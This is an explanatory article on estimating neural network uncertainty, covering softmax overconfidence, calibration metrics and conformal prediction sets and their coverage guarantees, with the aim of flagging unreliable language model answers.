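# Conformal prediction, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles: estimating neural network uncertainty and flagging unreliable language model answers

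## Uncertainty in neural network predictions and what a flag needs

A neural network is a function with many weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Uncertainty estimation assigns each prediction an uncertainty score, a number meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Research on it goes back at least to the Bayesian neural networks of the early 1990s. Three widely used approaches today are conformal prediction, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. With some changes, all three also apply to language models, networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

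Suppose someone gives a language model 1,000 factual questions and has time to check only some of the answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is one such set of questions. It asks, for example, which university awarded David Hibbett his Bachelor of Arts degree (the University of Massachusetts Amherst) and how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in 2017-18 (25). In the benchmark, a second model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The person with the 1,000 answers has no such grades and can't tell whether a number of games is right just by reading it.

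Whether a model declines to answer is a weak basis for deciding what to check, because rates of declining depend heavily on the model and on the wording of the request. *SimpleQA Verified*, a results page for the same questions from the research group Epoch AI, lists rates of 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction to guess, and the average rate across the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%.

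The alternative is to compute an uncertainty score for every answer and flag each answer whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Flagging here means withholding the answer, marking it as doubtful or sending it for checking. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, give the example of a post office that sorts letters by machine and has a person handle the zip codes the machine is uncertain about.

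### Softmax probabilities

The cheapest score is one the network already produces. A network that chooses among K answers ends in K raw numbers, the logits z_1 to z_K, which can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Doubling the logits raises the top probability to 0.997 without changing the order of the answers. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, and nothing in the formula ties those gaps to how often the network is right. Training does tie them to some degree, because the usual loss rewards high probability on the correct answer, but it has this effect only where there are training examples.

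Gal and Ghahramani illustrate the trouble with a sketch of a two-class problem. The training data lie between two vertical lines, and a curve fitted to them gives the logit at every point. Outside the lines the curve continues in the same direction, so at a distant point x* the logit is very high and the softmax converts it to a probability of 1. Many other curves would have fitted the same data but had different values at x*. Suppose three such curves give logits of 18, 8 and −2 there (invented numbers). The middle curve alone gives a probability of 0.9997. Passing each curve through the softmax and then averaging gives 0.71, which is much more sensible for a point far from any data. The overconfidence comes from using a single curve, a "point estimate", as if it were the only candidate.

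Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the sketched argument for ReLU networks, a very common type whose units output either zero or their input. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input eventually enters a region it never leaves, because there are only finitely many. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to α, and the largest softmax probability tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common repair known as temperature scaling, only slows this growth, so a threshold on the softmax output still misses these inputs.

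Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded, so their measurements are more relevant in practice. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and its average top probability on new photographs of the same kind was 0.949. On photographs of house numbers, where every possible answer is wrong, it was 0.800. This difference helps tell the two sets apart, but not reliably. A threshold that accepted 95% of the animals and vehicles would also accept 78% of the house numbers. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) partially addresses the problem by adding an extra class to the network, with a proof that this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

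The proof does not apply directly to a language model, whose inputs come from a fixed vocabulary, but a language model also uses a softmax, which at each step covers every token in the vocabulary. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that this distribution can be used directly when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test. For a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens. However, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that many wordings express the same meaning, so a low probability may reflect the choice of words rather than doubt about the fact.

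*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty, which belongs to the question, from confidence, which belongs to one particular answer. A flag has to assess the answer the language model gave, because that answer can be unlikely even when uncertainty about the question is low. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to one answer and 0.05 to another has low uncertainty, but if it draws its output at random from that distribution, as language models usually do, it will give the second answer one time in twenty.

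### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An answer can be uncertain because the input does not settle it. "What is the capital of this country?", an example from Liu and colleagues, has no single answer until someone names the country. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much the model learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as with the question about Matija Radović's games, and more data or a better model could reduce it. A system should ask the user to clarify in the first case and look the fact up in the second.

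The usual way to separate them needs several predictions for the same input, from several networks or from several versions of one. It also needs entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p(1) to p(K) the entropy is H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k), in bits: 0 when one answer has all the probability, and 1 when two answers have half each. Average the M predictions and take the entropy of the average. That total splits exactly in two:

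entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

Disagreement, also called mutual information or BALD, is the total entropy minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The average entropy is conventionally read as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Some pairs of predictions over two answers show how disagreement behaves.

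| First model | Second model | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The first three pairs all average to (0.5, 0.5), so they have the same total entropy. In the first pair, the models assign fairly high probability to different answers, while in the third, both models assign the two answers equal probability. If the second answer is correct, both models in the last pair are wrong but their disagreement is zero, so a flag based only on disagreement would miss the error.

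The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are less reliable than their popularity suggests. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the arithmetic of the split but reject the interpretation of its two parts as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A learner that knows nothing, and so treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, should have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, yet its disagreement is only 0.28 bits. A learner that has narrowed the options to "certainly yes" or "certainly no" gets the full 1 bit. The second row of the table shows a milder form of the same problem, since two models that favour different answers have a disagreement of only 0.12. Wimmer and colleagues add that the aleatoric part is an average over the learner's own beliefs, so it is wrong whenever those beliefs are.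 Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention because the same variation can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits uncertainty using variance instead of entropy. For one answer in the first row, this gives a total of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty drop to nearly random performance when the data has real aleatoric uncertainty.

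Much of this dispute doesn't matter for flagging. Someone who wants to catch wrong answers cares about errors from either source, and can use total entropy or disagreement as a score without believing that it isolates either one, as long as the score is higher on wrong answers. The distinction between sources matters again when the flag is also used to decide what happens next.

### Ranking answers and stating an error rate

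People use uncertainty scores to rank answers by their risk of being wrong and to estimate how often answers like a given one are wrong. A score can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

Suppose a model gets 700 of its 1,000 answers right, and three forecasters each give every answer a probability of being right. Forecaster A gives every answer 0.7. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 0.5 to the other 500, of which 250 are right. Forecaster C gives each answer half the probability that B does.

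The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC is 0.5 for A, since all its answers tie, and 0.74 for B. It is also 0.74 for C, because halving the numbers does not change their order.

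Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are right. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, stress that calibration is separate from accuracy, since a network may be accurate but miscalibrated or the reverse. The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of answers that are right, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. A and B, which are perfectly calibrated, score 0, while the badly calibrated C scores 0.35. The score depends on how one draws the bins, and even a perfect score can mean little by itself, since A scores 0 but doesn't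 help in choosing which answers to check.

Proper scoring rules measure both things at once. A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened, and it is proper if only stating the true probability gives a forecaster the best expected score. The Brier score is proper. For right-or-wrong outcomes, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A averages 0.21 and B averages 0.17 because B separates the safer answers from the riskier ones. Negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper and penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an answer is right 70% of the time, raising the stated probability from 0.7 to 0.99 increases the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29 and the expected negative log-likelihood (in natural logarithms) from 0.61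 to 1.39.

A score that ranks a language model's answers well can still be badly calibrated. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 scores on short answers to trivia questions from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Perplexity, which is based on the average probability of the answer's tokens, had one of the best AUROCs, 71.0%, but one of the worst calibration errors, 73.9%. Ecc, which measures how much several sampled answers resemble each other, had the lowest calibration error, 40.6%, but also the lowest AUROC, 36.6%, so picking answers to check at random would have worked better than using Ecc.

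### Acceptance rate and selective risk

For a given threshold, the acceptance rate is the share of answers left unflagged, and the selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Much of the literature calls the acceptance rate "coverage", but that word means something else in conformal prediction.

With forecaster B, flagging every answer below 0.9 gives an acceptance rate of 50% and a selective risk of 10%, compared with 30% with no flags. Checkers would look at 500 answers and find 250 of the 300 errors. With forecaster A, the only options are to flag everything or nothing. A model that declines some questions has in effect flagged them itself, so acceptance rate and selective risk apply there too. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, OpenAI's GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge and got 64.3%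 of the rest right. That is an acceptance rate of 87% and a selective risk of 35.7%.

Moving the threshold improves one number and worsens the other, and which matters more depends on the user. A team that can check 200 answers a day needs only a good ranking, since it can check the 200 with the highest scores. A team that has promised an error rate below 5% needs to know the selective risk at its threshold, which requires either calibrated probabilities or labelled examples to measure it on.

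### What each of the three methods supplies

Conformal prediction uses scores from any model to decide which candidate answers to keep. It sets the threshold using labelled examples kept out of training, called the calibration set, so that the kept answers include the right one at a chosen rate on average. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random units switched off and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. The deep ensemble method trains several networks separately from different random starts, then averages and compares their predictions.

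Conformal prediction is distribution-free, meaning its guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the data, as long as the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. Dropout and ensembles are model-based. They derive uncertainty from the networks themselves, so their estimates are only as good as the variety of networks they sample. In *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica draws a similar line between extrinsic and intrinsic methods and finds the conformal guarantee, which places no formal requirement on the score, almost too good to be true.

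A conformal procedure can meet its target without giving a useful result. If its scores are random numbers, with ten candidate answers per question and a target of 90%, it will meet the target by keeping about nine of the ten each time. Conformal prediction calibrates a score that another method, such as dropout or an ensemble, has to produce. Anastasios Angelopoulos, co-author of a tutorial on conformal prediction, suggested in a comment under Jessica's post thinking of it as an "insurance policy" on top of a method that does the intrinsic work.

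Conformal prediction's 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all questions, so it may not hold for the unflagged ones alone. Suppose the procedure narrows 400 of 1,000 questions down to a single answer, and the user accepts those answers and flags the rest. The guarantee allows about 100 misses in total. If all of them fell among the 400, the selective risk, or error rate among accepted answers, would be 25%.

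## Building prediction sets with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction grew out of research on randomness. Vladimir Vovk, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, studied what makes a particular sequence of zeros and ones look random. In a long row of zeros with a single 1 in it, a very short computer program can pick out the 1, but picking out one of the zeros takes a longer program that specifies its position. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) traces the nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input, to this notion of an item that stands out from the rest. Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators published the first forms of the method in 1998 and 1999.

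Their original version, now called full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate answer. It adds the new question to the training data with that candidate as its label, then checks after training whether the added example stands out from the rest. In *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, Nguyen, Barber and colleagues call this computationally infeasible for deep networks.

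The practical version is split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and others introduced in 2002. It trains the model once and sets the threshold on the calibration set, whose examples can't also be used for training. This is a drawback when labelled data are scarce, but much less of one if the network is already trained, because every labelled example can then go to calibration. Some methods in between, such as the jackknife+, train several models so that each example serves both purposes, but their proven coverage is only about 80% when the target is 90%. Romano, Sesia and Candès found in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) that such methods typically reached the target anyway.

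### The procedure step by step

The user starts with a trained network, a list of candidate answers, n labelled calibration cases held out from training, and an acceptable miss rate α. For 90% coverage, α is 0.1.

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which should be higher the worse answer y fits input x. For a network with a softmax output, the simplest choice is one minus the probability of y.
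2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, compute the score of every candidate and keep those that score q or less. They form the prediction set.

Suppose n = 500 and α = 0.1. Then (n + 1)(1 − α) is 450.9, which rounds up to 451, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the prediction set for a new question contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. Probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.03, 0.02) give scores of 0.30, 0.75, 0.97 and 0.98, so the set contains the first two answers. Probabilities of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) give a set of one answer, and (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) give a set of three.

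A set can also be empty. If a question has six candidate answers and the network spreads its probability evenly, each gets about 0.17 and none passes. With this score, someone who uses the sets to flag answers should treat an empty set as a sign of doubt, just like a set with several answers. When the threshold is below 0.5, an answer needs a probability above 0.5 to pass, so every set has one answer or none.

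Step 3 is easy to get wrong. The pseudocode in the paper by Romano and colleagues has "largest" where it should have "smallest". With 500 calibration cases, the 451st largest score is the 50th smallest, and using it as the threshold would cut coverage from 90% to about 10%.

An equivalent formulation gives each candidate a number of its own, the conformal p-value:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

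The prediction set contains every candidate whose p-value is above α. If 60 of the 500 calibration scores are at least as high as a candidate's score, its p-value is 61/501, or 0.12, and it is included in the set. If only 20 are, its p-value is 0.04 and it is left out. The p-value measures how unusual the question would look among the calibration cases if that candidate were the right answer. It is not the probability that the candidate is right.

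### The coverage guarantee and its proof

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data carries no information. Formally, the n calibration cases and the new case must have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Someone with 1,000 questions can therefore satisfy the assumption by shuffling them, looking up the answers to the first 500 and calibrating on those, but choosing the 500 easiest questions instead would violate it.

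Training examples can't serve as calibration cases because a network usually fits them better than it fits new ones. Their scores would be too low, and so would the threshold. A less visible form of the same problem can arise when a user compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smaller error. The guarantee no longer applies because the choice has favoured a model that does well on those particular cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give this as an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The user should choose the model and the score first, then calibrate on cases that played no part in the choice.

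To prove this, we assume for now that no two scores are equal. The correct answer to the new question also has a score, although we don't yet know which candidate it belongs to. Since the cases are exchangeable and the scoring rule is fixed, this score and the n calibration scores are also exchangeable. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, each with probability 1/(n + 1).

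The correct answer is in the prediction set if its score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower, because a score of higher rank has at least k calibration scores below it. There are k such ranks, so

coverage = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

Rounding up never lowers a number and adds less than 1 to it, which gives both bounds:

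1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

In the example with 500 cases, coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%, and the bounds are 90% and 90.2%.

The lower bound holds even when scores tie, but the upper bound requires distinct scores. For example, a model that gave every answer the same score would keep every candidate and have 100% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage exceeds the upper bound by at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Adding a tiny random amount to each score breaks the ties and restores the upper bound.

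The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new case. A threshold that covers just 90% of the calibration cases would cover slightly less than 90% of new cases. With ten calibration cases, that threshold would be the 9th smallest score, which gives a coverage of 9/11, or 82%. The formula uses the 10th smallest, which gives 10/11, or 91%. With 500 cases, the two thresholds are still one rank apart, but the coverage barely changes.

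### How many calibration cases to use

The guarantee holds for any n, but with too few cases the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and keeps every candidate, so the guarantee is met trivially. A finite threshold has to be one of the n scores, so k can't exceed n, and this requires n to be at least 1/α − 1. That is 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

There is a further reason to want more than the minimum. The 90% is an average over new questions and also over possible calibration sets, whereas a user normally draws one calibration set and keeps it. Coverage with that particular set may be higher or lower. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution (a stronger assumption than exchangeability) and there are no ties, coverage over an endless supply of new questions follows a known distribution:

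coverage for one fixed calibration set ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

The brackets here mean rounding down. To see where the Beta distribution comes from, replace each calibration score by the share of all possible cases that score no higher. These shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share that belongs to the threshold, so it is the k-th smallest of n such numbers, and the Beta distribution describes exactly that quantity. For a target of 90%, it gives these values:

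| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold score | Average coverage | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 |
| 500 | 451 | 90.0% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 90.0% | 0.3 |

A calibration set of nine cases has about a 13% chance of giving coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider a set of that size large enough for most purposes. Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many cases.

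Some users need 90% coverage from their own calibration set, not just on average across calibration sets. Raising the threshold slightly achieves this with high probability, as the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes. With 1,000 independent calibration cases, using roughly the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st reduces the chance of coverage below 90% to about 5%.

The spread also matters when testing an implementation. If a user calibrates on 1,000 cases and measures coverage on 1,000 others, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, because the test cases add variation. A result of 88% therefore doesn't prove there is a bug. A more sensitive test is to split the same data into calibration and test cases at random many times and average the results. This takes little compute, since the scores don't have to be recalculated.

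### What the score contributes

The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy, or even on the score being related to the question. With random scores and a 90% target, every candidate, right or wrong, has about a 90% chance of being included in the set, so inclusion is no evidence that a candidate is right.

The sizes of these sets are meaningless too. With four candidates per question, the set includes all four about 66% of the time and exactly one on about 4 questions in 1,000. Someone who took a single-answer set as a sign of confidence would accept those few answers, but only a quarter of them would be right, which is no better than guessing among the four.

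A programming mistake can have a similar effect, such as using the probability itself as the score instead of one minus the probability. The threshold might then be 0.99, and the procedure would keep every answer with a probability of 0.99 or less. If the network gave one answer a probability of 0.995, the procedure would discard that answer and keep all the others. Coverage would still be 90%, so checking coverage would not reveal the mistake, but checking the size of the sets would.

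Angelopoulos and Bates therefore treat the choice of score as an important engineering decision. They recommend plotting how often each set size occurs. A large average size suggests a weak score or a weak model. A wide range of sizes is usually a good sign, provided that the hard questions get the large sets.

### Adaptive prediction sets

If the network's probabilities are correct, using one minus the probability as the score produces the smallest sets, on average, of any score with the same overall coverage. Its drawback is that it applies a single probability cut-off to every question. The right answer to an easy question is far above the cut-off, but on a hard question many answers share the probability, so several plausible ones can fall below it.

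Romano and colleagues proposed a different score, called adaptive prediction sets (APS). If the network's probabilities were correct, one could build the set by adding answers from most to least probable until their total probability reached 90%. A candidate's score is this running total, including its own probability. For probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.03, 0.02), the scores are 0.70, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00. Because real networks' probabilities are not correct, calibration replaces the 90% with whatever total is needed, perhaps 93%, for the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

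In the full version, the score is the running total minus a random fraction of the candidate's own probability. Subtracting it smooths out the jumps between one answer and the next. If the top answer has probability 0.6 and the target coverage is 50%, always including that answer would exceed the target, so the randomized rule leaves it out one time in six.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Half of all questions are easy, with two possible answers whose true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The other half are hard, with five possible answers whose true probabilities are 0.40, 0.25, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.08. The network outputs exactly these probabilities, the calibration set is very large, and the target coverage is 90%.

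| Score | Easy questions: answers kept, coverage | Hard questions: answers kept, coverage | All questions: average size, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus probability | 1, 99% | 3, 82% | 2.0, 90.5% |
| APS without randomization | 1, 99% | 4, 92% | 2.5, 95.5% |
| APS with randomization | 0.9, 90% | 3.8, 90% | 2.4, 90% |

Using one minus the probability as the score gives the smallest sets and meets the target overall, but it misses the right answer on 18% of the hard questions. APS keeps a fourth answer on those questions and covers them properly. Without randomization, it overshoots the target because nearly half of the calibration cases have the same score of 0.99. Randomization brings coverage to exactly 90% on both kinds of question, but only by returning an empty set for one easy question in eleven. An empty set would be a poor reason to flag an answer there, since the network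 gives the top answer a probability of 0.99. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, people usually leave out the randomization in practice, and their own version of APS always keeps at least one answer.

The experiments by Romano and colleagues show the same pattern. On simulated data with ten classes, every method reached 90% coverage overall. They then searched for the part of the input space where each method did worst. The single cut-off's coverage there fell well below 90%, even with the true probabilities, while APS stayed close to 90%. APS still depends on good probabilities. On images of handwritten digits, it maintained coverage with a small neural network but undercovered parts of the data with a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, which apparently estimated the probabilities poorly.

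APS can also produce very large sets when there are many possible answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With one network and a target of 90%, the average APS set contained 19 categories. The sets are large because hundreds of categories have tiny probabilities, and the order of these categories is mostly chance. For some calibration photographs, the correct category is among them, so its running total is close to 1. If there are enough such photographs, the threshold is also close to 1, and reaching it on a new photograph can take dozens of categories.

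Their remedy, regularized adaptive prediction sets or RAPS, adds a penalty for low rank:

RAPS score = APS score + λ × max(0, rank − k_reg)

If k_reg is 5, the five most probable categories have no penalty, the sixth has a penalty of λ, the seventh has a penalty of 2λ, and so on. The penalty makes the score depend more on rank than on the unreliable tail probabilities. With the same network and the same coverage, the average set shrank from 19 categories to 2.

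Prediction sets should be small, but their size should also reflect how hard each input is. A rule that always returned the five most probable categories could reach 90% coverage with fairly small sets, yet its sets would be the same size for a clear photograph and an unrecognizable one. A user who wants to flag every question with more than one remaining answer needs small sets to indicate easy questions, so average size alone is not enough to choose between scores.

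### Intervals for numerical answers

When the answer is a number, there are too many candidates to check one by one, but the procedure still works because the values that pass the threshold usually form an interval. The simplest score is the residual, the absolute difference between the true value y and the network's prediction f(x). The prediction set is then f(x) ± q, where q is the calibration threshold. Suppose a network predicts how many games a basketball player played in a season, and q is 5. A prediction of 20 becomes an interval from 15 to 25, and every other player also gets an interval 10 games wide, regardless of how much information the network had about them.

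The scaled residual corrects this by dividing by an estimate u(x) of how large the error is likely to be:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / u(x), which gives the interval f(x) ± q × u(x)

With a threshold of 1.8, a prediction of 20 with an estimated error of 1 gives an interval from 18.2 to 21.8. If the estimated error is 4, the interval runs from 12.8 to 27.2. The width works as an uncertainty score, and a user can flag every prediction whose interval is too wide to be useful. The estimate u(x) may come from a second network trained to predict the size of the first one's errors. It has to be larger for predictions that need wider intervals, but its overall scale doesn't matter because calibration adjusts for it. If every u(x) were half as large, q would double and the intervals would stay the same.

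Scaled residuals always give an interval that is symmetric around the prediction, which suits some data badly, such as the number of games a player takes part in, which can't be less than zero. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer conformalized quantile regression. For 90% coverage, it trains a network to estimate a lower value that the true answer falls below 5% of the time and an upper value that it exceeds 5% of the time. The score is the distance from the true answer to the nearer end of this interval, counted as positive outside the interval and negative inside. Calibration then moves both ends outward by q. If the network's interval is 12 to 23 games and q is 1.5, the final interval is 10.5 to 24.5. If the network's intervals were too wide, q is negative and the procedure narrows them.

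## Checking where conformal coverage fails

A conformal procedure can meet a 90% coverage target and still miss the right answer every time for some kinds of question, because the 90% is an average over all questions. That average holds only while new questions are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Users therefore need to check whether coverage differs between kinds of question and whether the questions have changed since calibration.

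### Marginal and conditional coverage

Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. The prediction sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, so coverage is 90% overall. This average over all inputs is called marginal coverage, and it is the only kind the basic procedure guarantees. Conditional coverage would mean 90% coverage for each input.

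Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives each patient a likely range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Even with 95% marginal coverage, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

Milder coverage failures occur in real data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, built prediction sets for a spam filter with a target miss rate of 5%. Over eight runs, the sets missed the right label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. They missed it for 6.7% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% of those with many.

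### Why no method can cover every input

Vovk also proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data. The theorem applies to continuous inputs, where each exact input has zero probability of occurring. If a procedure guarantees 90% coverage at every input, then its set for any input must contain each candidate answer, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. With ten candidates, the set contains at least nine answers on average. With numerical answers, the expected length of the interval is infinite. A procedure that ignored the data and returned every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would give the same guarantee.

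The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses an exception so rare that the calibration data almost never include it. The proof takes any input x and any answer y, however implausible, and changes the distribution so that one case in a million is exactly x, with y as its right answer. Under the changed distribution, y is always right at x, so the coverage guarantee requires the set for x to contain y at least 90% of the time. But a calibration set of 1,000 cases has at most a 0.1% chance of including the exception. Without it, the data look just like data from the original distribution, so the procedure has to behave the same way. The set for x therefore contains y at least 89.9% of the time under the original distribution too. Making the exception rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as one likes.

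The theorem applies even to well-behaved data, because the procedure cannot determine whether its data are well behaved. It does not strictly apply to text, where a particular question can have a positive probability, but the same argument works for any question too rare to appear in the calibration set. If one question in a million is x, its right answer could change without visibly affecting 1,000 calibration cases.

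Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however one defines the group. Marginal coverage of 99.5% is enough, because the misses then affect at most 0.5% of people. Even if they all fell in one group of 10%, that group's miss rate would be at most 5%. Such a high target usually makes the prediction sets very large, but Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, no distribution-free method can do substantially better. Getting smaller sets requires choosing in advance which groups the guarantee will cover.

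### Measuring coverage by group and by set size

Unlike the theorem, a check on actual data requires only labelled test cases not used in training or calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend computing coverage separately for each group, such as each age range or subject area, and reporting the lowest figure. In the example with groups A and B, that figure would be zero.

If there are no obvious groups, one can group the test cases by the size of their prediction sets, such as one answer, two answers, and three or more, and compute coverage for each group. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, with one minus the probability as the score, this check would show that the sets of three answers had only 82% coverage. If a user accepts single-answer sets and flags the rest, coverage among the single-answer sets is the share of accepted answers that are right.

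Neither check is conclusive. If every set in the example with groups A and B had one answer, the check by size would show 90% coverage and miss the problem. A check by group only finds failures in the groups that someone thought to measure. Small groups can also produce false alarms. If a user tests ten groups of 50 cases each, and true coverage is 90% in all of them, the lowest measured coverage will average about 83% by chance.

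### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest remedy is to run the calibration step separately in each group and use that group's threshold for new cases. This works because cases within a group remain exchangeable, so the original proof applies to each group. The groups can't overlap, and the user has to define them without looking at the calibration scores.

Suppose an answer's score is one minus its probability, and the threshold is 0.6 for geography questions and 0.95 for sports questions. An answer with a probability of 0.1 has a score of 0.9, so it stays in the set for a sports question but not for a geography question. Separate thresholds give sports questions larger sets, and so more flags, but don't make the model any better at answering them.

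The main drawback is the need for more labelled data, because each group needs its own calibration set. Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100 cases. If a group makes up 1% of all questions, finding 100 cases by random sampling takes about 10,000 questions. Sampling extra cases directly from that group takes far fewer questions, and is valid as long as the sampling within the group is random.

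A variant guarantees coverage for each possible right answer instead of each kind of input. Because the right answer to a new question is unknown, the procedure compares each candidate's score with a threshold computed from calibration cases where that candidate was right. In Vovk's spam experiment, this brought the share of prediction sets that left out the right answer to 5.1% for legitimate email and 5.2% for spam.

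### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Many useful groups overlap. For example, a question can be about medicine, written in French and unusually long. Splitting the data into every combination of groups soon leaves too few cases in each. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, address this with a threshold that depends on the input. In the version for groups, the threshold is a sum of numbers, one for each group the question belongs to. If the numbers are 0.6 for all questions, 0.2 for medicine and 0.1 for French, a medical question in French has a threshold of 0.9.

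The method sets these numbers by minimizing the pinball loss. For 90% coverage, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Suppose 90 of 100 medical questions have scores below their thresholds and 10 have scores above. Raising the number for medicine slightly adds 90 × 0.1 = 9 to the loss per unit and removes 10 × 0.9 = 9, so moving it doesn't reduce the loss. The best fit therefore has about 90% coverage within each group, even when the groups overlap.

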